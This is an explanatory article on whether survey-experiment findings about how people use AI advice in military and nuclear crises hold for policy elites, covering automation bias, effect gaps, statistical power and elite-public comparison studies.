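# AI advice in international crises: do results from public samples hold for policy elites?

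## What is being asked, and who counts as a policy elite?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help governments detect an attack, sort intelligence and choose a response. Researchers in political science and psychology study when people accept or reject this advice in an international crisis, and whether it makes them more willing to use force. Most of their evidence comes from online surveys of the public. In a real crisis, the decisions would be made by policy elites, people whose office or profession gives them a part in security decisions, such as leaders, legislators, officials, senior officers and professional analysts. Researchers disagree about how well the public's answers predict those of elites.

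On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that an American nuclear strike was on its way. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, rejected the warning as a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had.

No one can rerun that night with a hundred other officers in Petrov's place, so researchers write imaginary crises and put them to people they can reach. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from a machine or a human analyst. Schwartz and Horowitz described a Russian nuclear threat to two panels of British citizens, about 1,860 people in total, before they put it to 117 Members of Parliament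 (MPs). Very few people on an online panel will ever have to make such a judgement in a real crisis.

### Survey experiments and decision aids

Both studies are survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to read versions of a scenario that differ in one feature. Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the first public study, some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision and others read that a computer would. Random assignment should make the two groups similar on average in age, politics and temperament, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause. This difference is called the treatment effect. Because it is an average, an effect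 of ten points may mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

A decision aid is a system that gives a human decision-maker an assessment or recommendation to accept or reject. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish these systems from automated self-defence, in which a machine calculates and carries out a response. A decision aid may raise a warning, as on Petrov's shift. It may also identify an object. The American Maven Smart System, for example, uses computer vision to help find targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that US Central Command used it in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Finally, a decision aid may recommend an action. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*,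 warns that commanders under pressure could receive algorithm-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions.

Citing earlier research, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people tend to over-rely more on an aid that recommends a specific action than on one that supports their analysis. Findings about how people use AI to identify aircraft may therefore not hold when an AI recommends a strike.

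Observers also disagree about how close AI is to nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are spending billions on AI, but not on its use in nuclear decisions. Erskine and Miller expect AI to reach leaders indirectly, through intelligence analysis. A president could then formally make the decision but in practice endorse an AI output that nobody in the room can check.

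### Relying on a machine too much, or too little

Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion as relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. They define both errors relative to accuracy because following a machine is not in itself an error. An aid that is right nine times in ten, for example, deserves a good deal of trust.

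Automation bias can be an error of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. Automation bias can also be an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows. Jovchevski and colleagues call either error automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available, so they would not apply the term to a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing on the instruments conflicts with it.

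The standard military example of algorithm aversion comes from 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement.

The same group can be prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because the first can occur only when the aid is wrong and the second only when it is right. A user can make both errors even when their overall rate of reliance matches the aid's accuracy. For example, if an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user might follow it in 80 cases that include all 20 in which it is wrong. That user also rejects 20 correct recommendations and makes 40 errors in total, whereas always following the aid would produce 20.

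Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592 trials of the aircraft task by young, university-educated members of the public. Respondents followed wrong advice from the machine in 9% of the trials and rejected correct advice in 45%. The 45% figure probably overstates distrust of machines, since a person who sticks to a first answer may be confident in it.

An older experiment shows that stated trust is a poor guide to how much people rely on automated advice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of about four of its six wrong directives. They also missed an average of 2.4 out of six events that the aid failed to announce,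 while students without an aid missed 0.2. The aid still improved performance overall, from 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

None of this proves that people defer to machines in particular, because they might make the same mistakes when a human advises them. Researchers test this by presenting identical advice under two labels, as Horowitz and Kahn did with "AI algorithm" and "human analyst". The source effect is the difference in how far people follow the advice under each label. If a fifth of respondents follow wrong advice under either label, the source effect is zero, and those respondents are too willing to follow advice from either source.

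### Who stands in for the decision-makers

Very few people can order a nuclear strike. In the United States, Erskine and Miller note, only the president has the authority. In China, according to AI Frontiers, it rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, accept that researchers often can't reach presidents and prime ministers, and suggest advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior military officials as proxies. In practice, researchers have included a broader range of people.

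| Respondents | What links them to security decisions | Distance from a decision on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | They train to become officers | Very far: decades of service separate most of them from senior command |
| Serving soldiers | They operate weapons, sensors and decision aids | Far from the choice itself, though a few handle warnings or carry out orders |
| War-college officers | They are preparing for senior command and staff posts | Closer: some will plan operations or brief leaders |
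| Civil servants | They draft policy and advise ministers | Varies with the post, from remote to the leader's own staff |
| Legislators | They debate the use of force and hold governments to account | Usually outside the room, though some become ministers |
| Think-tank experts | They analyse security policy, and some move in and out of government | Outside the chain of command, with influence mostly before a crisis |

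Dietrich and colleagues define elites as core decision-makers in top positions, which excludes cadets. Kahn and colleagues questioned cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point as a proxy for officers, arguing that the Army draws its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point graduates and that cadets already receive military and AI training. This argument relies partly on the careers the cadets are expected to have. They were just under 23 on average, and their later service may change how they treat advice.

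People of lower rank can also matter in a crisis, though. Petrov had no power to launch a missile, but his judgement determined what the Soviet leadership would hear. Horowitz and Kahn observe that relatively low-level military personnel, not elites in the White House, would be the ones telling one aircraft from another. Lieutenants are therefore better subjects than ministers for a study of that task, while ministers are better for a study of the choice whether to retaliate. Even then, a minister's answers are evidence about a president only if the two would react alike, so sampling elites reduces the problem of using stand-ins but does not remove it.

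### Level gaps and effect gaps

Suppose researchers ask people whether they support a military strike and tell some of them that an AI system recommends it. Among the public, support rises from 40% without the recommendation to 50% with it. Among elites, it rises from 10% to 20%.

In each condition, the public is 30 percentage points more favourable to the strike than officials are. This difference in average answers is the level gap. The AI's recommendation raises support by 10 points in both groups, so the effect gap, the difference between their treatment effects, is (50 − 40) − (20 − 10) = 0. A prediction based on the public would therefore overestimate officials' support for the strike by 30 percentage points, but it would correctly estimate how much the recommendation increases that support.

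The effect gap is also the change in the level gap from one condition to the other. If elite support had stayed at 10% in both, the level gap would have grown from 30 points to 40, and the effect gap would be 10 points. Two groups can also have the same average support across conditions but react in opposite ways, as they would if elite support fell from 50% to 40% while public support rose from 40% to 50%. An effect gap of zero in percentage points is not zero in proportional terms here, because a rise from 10% to 20% doubles support, while a rise from 40% to 50% increases it by only a quarter.

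A large level gap is therefore weak evidence of an effect gap. Schwartz and Horowitz make this point about nuclear weapons, where earlier studies found that elites and the public differed widely in their baseline support for using them. Floor effects also complicate the comparison, because if only 5% of officials support a strike before treatment, no treatment can lower their support by ten percentage points, however strongly they react to it.

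Either kind of gap may be a compositional difference, meaning one that comes from sex, age or education rather than from office or experience. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues compared cadets, 72% of whom were men, with young members of the public, 43% of whom were men. If men and women treat advice differently, part of any gap between the two groups is compositional. Peez, of Goethe University Frankfurt, tested for such differences in a paired experiment, which gives elites and the public the same or nearly the same scenario. The elite respondents were 253 staff members of the US executive branch, the subject was Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the analysis separated baseline attitudes from decision-making.

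### Two reasons to study the public

Researchers disagree about whether the public can stand in for leaders. Horowitz and Kahn defend the practice where theory gives no reason to expect a difference, and they argued in 2023 that elites did not yet have the decades of experience with AI that would give them different decision-making habits. Dietrich and colleagues are much more doubtful because they think long experience changes how elites weigh risks and which rules of thumb they use, and that asking citizens to imagine themselves in office does not supply that experience. They cite a 2014 study by Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which playing the part of leaders mostly made hawkish citizens more hawkish and dovish citizens more dovish. The disagreement is about the effect gap. The public is a useful stand-in in an experiment only if it reacts as leaders do, even if the two groups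 start from different levels.

The other reason to study the public is that public opinion can constrain leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government suffers less political damage for backing down from a nuclear threat if its citizens are willing to back down, and that public defiance would make it more determined to resist. This argument works even if leaders and citizens react quite differently to the threat. It requires only that leaders care what the public thinks, and there is experimental evidence that they do.

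The constraint argument is weaker for decision aids. Voters may object beforehand to a government's plan to rely on such a system, or punish the government afterwards for a disaster, but they will not see the warning on the screen in the minutes when an officer has to judge it. The value of experiments that ask the public to accept or reject a machine's advice in a crisis therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the public's responses match those of the people who would make the decision.

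## What would show that a public result holds for elites?

How closely the public has to match elites depends on how the result will be used. Suppose an AI system's recommendation raises public support for a strike from 40% to 50%. Saying the result holds for elites could mean only that the recommendation raises their support too, by some amount. It could mean that their support also rises by about ten points. Or it could mean that their support also goes from about 40% to about 50%, so that a survey of citizens could be used to forecast what officials will do.

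| Respondents | Support without the recommendation | Support with it | Effect | What carries over from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 50% | +10 points | |
| Elite group A | 10% | 13% | +3 points | Sign |
| Elite group B | 10% | 20% | +10 points | Sign and size |
| Elite group C | 40% | 50% | +10 points | Sign, size and level |

Group A's reaction is enough to support a theory that machine advice makes people more willing to use force, but policy decisions usually need more evidence. Suppose a training course makes citizens ten percentage points less likely to follow a false alarm. Before paying for the course, a defence ministry will want to know whether it would have about the same effect on officers. To forecast how many false alarms officers would still follow after the course, the ministry also needs to know how often they follow them without it.

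Levels are also easy to get wrong because officials have reasons to give safe answers. Dietrich and colleagues point out that elites acting in an official capacity are under pressure to present themselves and their state in a good light. If this pressure lowers an MP's stated support for a strike by the same amount in every condition, the measured level of support will be too low, but the treatment effect won't change.

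Political scientists call these questions of external validity, the extent to which a result applies beyond the people studied. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% mentioned the issue, but very few had a dedicated discussion of it. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* describes a similar pattern in international relations, where researchers spent years improving the internal validity of their experiments (whether they measure the effect correctly in their own sample) before newer research examined how widely the results apply.

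Findley and colleagues separate generalisability, an inference from a sample to the population it came from, from transportability, an inference to a population that nobody sampled. A survey of British adults may generalise to British adults. Researchers have to transport its result to cabinet ministers, because an online panel contains practically none. The error that comes from studying the wrong people is

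error = share of the target population left out × (effect among those included − effect among those left out).

If the target is the cabinet and no minister took part, the share of the target who did not take part is one, so the error equals the effect gap. The level gap does not appear in the formula.

Findley and colleagues list treatments, outcomes, settings, time and mechanisms, as well as people, as things that can differ between an experiment and a crisis. A paired experiment changes only the people, so an officer who takes part is still answering a survey, without the pressure of a crisis or an order to give. Findley and colleagues also warn that these differences can interact, so a result might survive a change of year or a change of outcome measure, but not both together. For example, a finding about the public in 2023 might have held for officers that year, and might still hold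 for the public now, yet fail for officers now if they have since trained with AI systems and most citizens have not.

### How large a gap can a small elite sample reveal?

To put the effect gap in symbols, let P₁ and P₀ be the public's average answers with and without the treatment, and E₁ and E₀ those of elites. The gap is then a difference of differences:

effect gap = (P₁ − P₀) − (E₁ − E₀).

Random assignment makes the difference inside each pair of brackets a fair estimate of a treatment effect, but it doesn't make the comparison between the brackets fair, because researchers don't randomly assign who becomes a minister. A gap between the effects may therefore be compositional.

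All four averages contain sampling error, and the errors add up. Take an outcome measured in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for how widely answers vary from person to person. With N people split equally between two versions of a scenario, each average has a variance of 2/N, so the treatment effect has a variance of 4/N. For 800 citizens and 117 elites, the number of MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's study, the standard error of the gap is

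√(4/800 + 4/117) ≈ √(0.005 + 0.034) ≈ 0.20 SD.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the conventional 5% threshold, this requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.55 SD. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly divided, one SD is 50 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 28 points, nearly three times the public's whole reaction in the example above.

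Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small elite sample. Surveying a million citizens would reduce the smallest gap the study could reliably detect only from 0.55 to 0.52 SD. If all 650 members of the House of Commons took part alongside the original 800 citizens, that threshold would still be about 0.30 SD. To detect a gap of 0.2 SD, a study with 5,000 citizens would need about 930 elites, more than the total number of MPs.

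Testing more versions of the scenario makes gaps harder to detect. If the researchers divide both samples among four versions and compare two of them, the smallest gap they can reliably find rises to about 0.78 SD. Dietrich and colleagues therefore advise researchers to run a power analysis beforehand, pilot the experiment, and keep only the most important treatments. Low power is also a problem in political science more broadly. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, cite an estimate that the average power of studies in the field is just 11%.

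### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose a treatment shifts the public's responses by 0.3 SD on average but has no effect on elites. A study with 800 citizens and 117 elites would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting this difference. A careless reader would take the likely result, no significant difference, to mean that elites react as the public does.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that elites are immune because an effect is significant only among the public. Suppose the treatment moves both groups by 0.3 SD. The study would almost certainly find a significant effect among the 800 citizens, but it would have only a 37% chance of finding one among the 117 elites. About six times in ten, the effect would be significant for the public and not for elites, simply because the elite sample is smaller. Whether elites respond differently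 should be judged from the estimated gap between the two effects, with its margin of error.

Two groups can also look alike because the treatment failed. If nobody notices the sentence that attributes the advice to a machine, it will have no effect on either group, and the groups will show no difference. Guntermann and Lenz raise this possibility about a meta-analysis of 162 treatments given to elites and the public, because only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. A manipulation check, such as a later question about who gave the advice, would at least show whether respondents noticed the wording.

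An equivalence test is better than an ordinary test for showing that two groups are similar. An ordinary test assumes that the gap between them is zero, and a small study tends to provide too little evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is large enough to matter, so researchers need evidence that it is smaller before they can claim similarity. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine works like the branded one.

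The researchers first choose a margin, say 0.2 SD, preferably before they see the data. They then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect gap lies between −0.2 and 0.2 SD. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) With 800 citizens and 117 elites, the interval extends about 0.33 SD on either side of the estimate, so even an estimated gap of zero would not show that the true gap is smaller than 0.2 SD. The researchers would need a margin of about 0.58 SD to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the groups react identically. That is 29 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, which few people would consider small enough to call the groups equivalent.

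A small paired experiment often cannot show whether a public result holds for elites. A very large one can find a difference between the public and elites that is statistically significant but too small to matter.

### Reweighting the public

Reweighting is a way to check whether an effect gap is compositional, and sometimes to predict an elite effect without questioning any elites.

Suppose an AI recommendation raises support for a strike by 2 points among people who know AI well and by 12 points among everyone else. If k is the share of a group that knows AI well, the group's average effect is

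2k + 12(1 − k).

If an effect is 2 points among knowledgeable people and 12 points among everyone else, a public that is 20% knowledgeable shows an average effect of 0.4 + 9.6 = 10 points. An elite that is 80% knowledgeable shows 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 points. The averages differ by six points even though a knowledgeable minister and a knowledgeable citizen react identically.

A researcher with only the public data could have predicted the 4 points by reweighting the public sample to match the elite's knowledge of AI. Each knowledgeable citizen would get a weight of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and everyone else a weight of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If a paired experiment then found an elite effect of 4 points, knowledge of AI would be enough to explain the gap between the public and the elite. If it found 9 points, the 5-point difference from the prediction would need another explanation. Reweighting makes the estimate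 less precise. In a sample of 800, the 160 knowledgeable citizens would carry 80% of the weight, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from an unweighted sample of 246.

The prediction depends on three assumptions. One is that the researchers have measured the trait that changes people's reactions, and measured it the same way in both groups. Age and sex are easy to record, but they improve the prediction only if reactions differ by age or sex. For example, the larger share of men among the West Point cadets could produce a six-point gap in effects only if the effects on men and women differed by about 21 points. Command experience or willingness to take risks may matter more, but researchers seldom measure either in online panels.

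The public sample must also contain people with the relevant trait. Researchers can give extra weight to citizens who understand AI, but they can't do the same for people who have judged a missile warning if the panel has none. Having one or two retired officers on the panel would hardly help, because the whole estimate would depend on their answers.

Finally, holding office must not itself change how a person reacts. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because it requires a citizen with a minister's age, education, knowledge and temperament to react as the minister would. Dietrich and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, noting that elected politicians depend on the support of voters and key groups, and that ambassadors in international organisations bargain within instructions from their capitals. To illustrate how little role-play helps, they cite an experiment in which students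 played a top foreign policy adviser to the president and made funding recommendations from a few simplified facts, probably for the first time in their lives.

Researchers who care only about the sign of an effect can make a weaker assumption. They might test citizens, cadets and staff officers, expecting some of these groups to react more strongly than ministers and others less strongly. If the effect is positive in every group, and the effect for ministers lies within the range of the groups' effects, it must be positive for ministers too. The argument fails if ministers are more extreme than every group tested, which is a real possibility for people who have spent decades in politics.

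### When elites start near zero

If the public and elites start at different levels of support, a treatment can have different effects in percentage points even when it multiplies both groups' odds of support by the same factor. A rise in public support from 40% to 50% takes the odds from 2:3 to 1:1, which multiplies them by 1.5. For elites who start at 10%, the same factor takes the odds from 1:9 to 1:6, which is about 14% support. The effect is therefore ten points for the public and about four for elites.

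The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many officials would change their minds, while odds may better describe how persuasive the recommendation is to people who start with different views. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward can make a gap between the groups appear or disappear. They can also make the choice of scale matter less by piloting and revising the scenario until neither group is nearly unanimous, or by asking respondents how likely they would be to approve a strike, from 0 to 100, instead of asking for a yes or no. A 0-to-100 answer would record a minister's shift from 2 to 8, which a yes-or-no answer would probably miss.

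The six-point gap here is as large as the one that knowledge of AI produced in the reweighting example. A paired experiment that reported only the two average effects could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Getting more from each respondent

One remedy for a small sample is a within-subject design, in which every respondent judges the scenario both with and without the machine's recommendation. The gain in precision depends on how strongly each person's two answers correlate. If the correlation is 0.8, then 117 elites who see both versions yield as precise an estimate as 1,170 who see only one. At that correlation, using the design with both elites and the public would cut the smallest gap that the researchers could reliably find from 0.55 to about 0.18 SD.

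Repetition may change the answers. Someone who has just rejected a strike may reject it again to appear consistent, or may guess what the researchers are looking for. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2020), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs in six studies and found that repeated measurement made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. However, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* reports that repeated measurement consistently made effects smaller in six classic political science experiments, run in different designs on a total of 13,163 American adults. The reduction was slight and the gain in precision large, so the paper still largely recommends the method.

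Asking each person repeated questions is a good way to estimate a single effect, but it can distort a comparison between elites and the public. Politicians may feel more pressure than ordinary citizens to be consistent, because their opponents keep track of their changes of position. Repeated questions would then shrink the effect more among politicians, making the two groups appear to differ even if the effect is the same in both. Using the same design for both groups does not solve this problem, and the large test on American adults cannot show how serious it is.

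### Who answers an elite survey?

Recruiting more elites would be the obvious solution if they were willing to take part. Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, found response rates ranging from 10% in some mail and online surveys of American legislators to 90% in a few studies of members of parliament. In their analysis of 342 surveys of political elites from 1987 to 2017, response rates were 21 percentage points lower for paper surveys and 23 points lower for online surveys than for face-to-face interviews, after adjusting for differences between countries and survey projects. Paying participants is of limited use because, as Dietrich and colleagues note, anti-corruption rules forbid many officials to accept money. Persistence works better, and some researchers contact a politician as many as nine times.

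The politicians who are easiest to recruit are often not the ones who would matter most in a crisis. In Vis and Stolwijk's data, compared with members of the European Parliament, response rates were 18 percentage points higher for candidates for national parliaments and 16 points higher for local and regional politicians. A researcher can therefore gain statistical power by recruiting politicians who are less involved in security decisions.

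A survey of elites gives distorted results when the people who reply would react differently from those who don't. For example, officials who are curious about AI may be more likely to open a questionnaire about it. If, in the reweighting example, 95% of the elites who replied knew AI well, compared with 80% of all elites, the measured effect would be 2.5 points instead of 4. A low response rate does not by itself distort the results. Vis and Stolwijk describe an experiment in which about 30% of American state legislators answered a survey by mail and about 10% answered online, yet both groups were representative of the legislators as a whole.

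Correcting for this requires information about each respondent, which elites may be reluctant to give. A few facts such as age, party and ministry can identify an official. In a study of when donors suspend foreign aid, Haley Swedlund had to promise respondents that she would not identify their agencies. Elites also talk to one another, so an MP who has read one version of a scenario may hear about the other from a colleague.

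An MP's assistant may also fill in the questionnaire in the MP's place, particularly online, so Vis and Stolwijk suggest asking at the end whether the respondent is the politician or a member of staff. If a quarter of the answers came from assistants who react as the public does, a true effect gap of 0.4 SD would be measured as 0.3, and elites would look more like the public than they are. In-person interviews largely remove this doubt. Guntermann and Lenz expected that such interviews might also reveal larger gaps, but found that the average gap was about the same as in other studies.

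## Do elites and the public usually respond alike in foreign-policy experiments?

In most paired experiments, elites and the public do not differ to a statistically significant degree in how they react to a treatment. In the largest collection, which covers 162 treatments from 26 studies, the two groups differed significantly on 19. But the collection provides little evidence about crises in which AI gives the advice, and there are good reasons to expect people in high office to decide differently from everyone else.

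### The case for a gap

One of those reasons is experience, according to Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*. They identified 18 psychological traits that could affect political decisions and found some evidence that experience changes six of them. Experienced people seem less averse to losses and more cooperative. They may think further ahead in repeated games, anticipate other players' reasoning better and find a suitable rule of thumb for a complicated problem more quickly. They are also more prone to overconfidence.

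Much of this evidence comes from outside politics. In a trust game, Swiss airline pilots passed more money to a partner when they knew the partner was also a pilot. They trusted students less. Chess grandmasters overestimated how many moves they could recall, while novices generally judged themselves more accurately. These findings don't by themselves show that foreign ministers differ from voters in the same ways.

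Skill also transfers poorly from one task to another. World-class players of the board game Go easily beat novices, but do only slightly better than them at a similar game on the same board. A long career in government may therefore be poor preparation for a particular kind of crisis, and a president facing a first missile warning would be a novice. Hafner-Burton and colleagues classify George W. Bush, Donald Rumsfeld, Condoleezza Rice and Colin Powell as novices when they confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment in 2002. They argue that by 2006, when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon, the administration had learned to signal its resolve more effectively. Two episodes cannot show that experience caused the improvement, especially since the Iraq war began between them.

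Selection alone could produce a gap between elites and the public. People reach the top partly through their schools, connections and early performance, so they may have been unusual before they took office. Cadets at an elite academy should already react somewhat like generals if selection causes the gap, but much like other people their age if experience does.

Leaders also differ from citizens answering a questionnaire because they are accountable for their decisions and can lose office over them. *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) describes a theory in which leaders decide in two stages. They first discard any option that would hurt them politically, however good it looks on military or economic grounds, and then weigh the remaining options. If a leader has discarded a strike at the first stage, an AI system's recommendation to launch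 one may have no effect on the leader, even if it raises public support for the strike by ten points.

### Officers, students and the urge to act

Vedlitz and colleagues tested this theory on 50 officers at the US National Defense University and 46 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Each person chose between three technologies for combating terrorism (border-crossing sensors, environmental monitors and equipment for local emergency responders) and doing nothing. A computer showed how each option rated on military, economic and political grounds. Each rating was hidden in a box that the person had to click to open, so the researchers could see how much information people used and in what order. They also varied whether scientists expected the technologies to work and whether the scenario presented funding prospects optimistically or pessimistically.

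In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) report that more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended doing something. The officers also opened fewer information boxes. Vedlitz and colleagues found that experienced decision-makers tended to act even when doing nothing had the highest rating. In *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment*, Mintz (2012) reports that the officers fixed on one option and often ignored critical information.

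Mintz and colleagues conclude that the two groups are very different and that using students to play national security decision-makers may bias results. That warning is fair for anyone forecasting what officers will choose. However, the main result is a gap of more than 23 percentage points between the groups' overall responses, which doesn't show that officers reacted differently to the scientists' doubts or to the funding message. With so few participants, the study could reliably have detected a difference in those reactions only if it was larger than about 1.1 SD. The officers were also studying leadership and the students political science, so the gap may partly reflect age or an interest in military careers from before the officers served.

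### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested whether elites and the public respond differently to experiments in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). According to Guntermann and Lenz, Kertzer collected pairs of randomized experiments, one on elites and one on the public, and accepted convenience samples, such as students, in place of the general public. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, Kertzer calculated the difference between its effects on the two groups.

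The gap was significant at the 5% level for 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24%. Some of these results are probably false alarms, because 162 tests would produce about eight significant results by chance even if elites and the public always reacted identically. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a researcher declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least that large if there were no true gap. It then looks for the last result in the ranking, in position k, that satisfies

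p ≤ (k ÷ 162) × 0.05.

That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. Nineteen results were significant, so the largest p-value among them must have been about 0.006 or less. Kertzer concluded that effects on elites and the public do not differ significantly in size 88% of the time.

This doesn't mean that 88% of the treatments affected the two groups equally. The 39 results that were significant before the correction are nearly five times as many as chance would produce, so some of the gaps must be real. How many depends on how good the studies were at detecting them. If g is the share of treatments with a real gap, the expected share of significant results is

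0.05 × (1 − g) + power × g.

Setting this equal to 24% gives a g of about 25% if the studies had 80% power, and about 42% if they had 50% power. A typical political science study has less than 50% power.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy attitudes of elites and the public outside experiments, using 12 waves of American surveys between 1975 and 2018. The surveys included 5,741 foreign policy leaders, 20,479 members of the public and 1,504 matched questions. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, so much of the disagreement came from the groups' different demographic makeup.

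Leaders' and the public's views can be highly correlated even when their levels of support differ widely. If leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public to every policy in the survey, the correlation would be 1. The demographic adjustment can show that a highly educated older citizen thinks much as a minister does, but a forecast of cabinet decisions has to start from the ministers' actual views, because ministers make those decisions.

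### What happens when a treatment works

Guntermann and Lenz checked whether Kertzer's result depended on which treatments he counted. They removed 23 that they considered placebos, manipulation checks or not political. For example, one study tested whether newspaper opinion pieces changed people's views, but 12 of its 16 comparisons concerned issues that the articles did not discuss. After the removal, the share of gaps between elites and the public that were significant after correction remained about 12%.

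Guntermann and Lenz then pooled similar treatments from the same study, which makes each estimate more precise. The share rose to 23%, but the average gap hardly changed when they gave more weight to precise estimates. They concluded that Kertzer's claim held in both tests. It also largely held when they looked only at treatments important enough to appear in a paper's abstract, or only at elite samples of more than 50 people.

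The result was much weaker among treatments that had a clear effect on somebody.

| Treatments included | Number | Significant elite-public gaps after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's treatments | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| Without placebos and similar cases | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| Similar treatments pooled | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Pooled, more than 50 elites | 69 | 18 (26%) |
| Pooled, significant effect on the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
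| Pooled, significant effect on elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

The gap between the two groups was significant only 7% of the time when a treatment had no significant effect on either, but 63% of the time when it had a significant effect on both. Guntermann and Lenz warn that these subsets are too small to support strong conclusions. They argue that political scientists need more experiments with treatments that demonstrably work before they can say with confidence that elites and the public respond alike.

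The 63% figure for treatments that moved elites is probably too high. In a small sample, an effect is significant only if the estimate is large, so the significant effects include some that chance has exaggerated. Exaggerated effects on elites make the gap between elites and the public look bigger. This is less of a problem for treatments that moved the public, if the public samples were larger.

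The 12 out of 28 is therefore the most useful figure for someone who has found an effect among the public and wants to know whether it holds for elites, since researchers seldom want to generalize from a treatment that had no effect. Even when the gap between elites and the public is significant, the public result can still be useful, because the effect may have the same sign in both groups.

Elites and the public sometimes differ even in the direction of their response. Guntermann and Lenz cite Steven Rosenzweig's research on politicians who support political violence. Citizens thought voters would reject such candidates, while elites thought that, if anything, violence might help them. An average over 162 treatments can hide a disagreement like this on an important question.

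Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of elites and the public in the control groups. The correlation was 0.87 without any demographic adjustment, at the high end of what Kertzer had found after adjustment. Most of these questions had nothing to do with foreign policy. The counterterrorism study was an exception to the pattern.

### Reactions to the public's views on Russia

Peez's *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* describes an experiment from the winter of 2022–23 in which the 253 executive branch staff members mentioned earlier and 1,004 members of the public said whether the United States should increase sanctions on Russia. Some respondents first read that 80% of the public supported more sanctions.

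| | Without the poll | With the poll | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54.8% | 70.4% | +15.6 points |
| Executive staff | 68.0% | 76.3% | +8.3 points |

Support for more sanctions was 13 points higher among staff than among the public without the poll, and 6 points higher with it. Staff support could not rise as much because it was already higher, but this probably doesn't fully explain why the poll had a smaller effect on staff. The poll roughly doubled the public's odds of supporting more sanctions, but multiplied the staff's odds by only about 1.5.

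Peez concludes that the public was far more responsive to the poll. The 7-point gap in effects is in that direction, but if half of each sample saw the poll, its margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true gap could easily be zero. The gap in levels is more certain, with a margin of about 9 points. Both gaps shrank when Peez matched the staff to similar members of the public, which is consistent with Kertzer's finding that composition matters.

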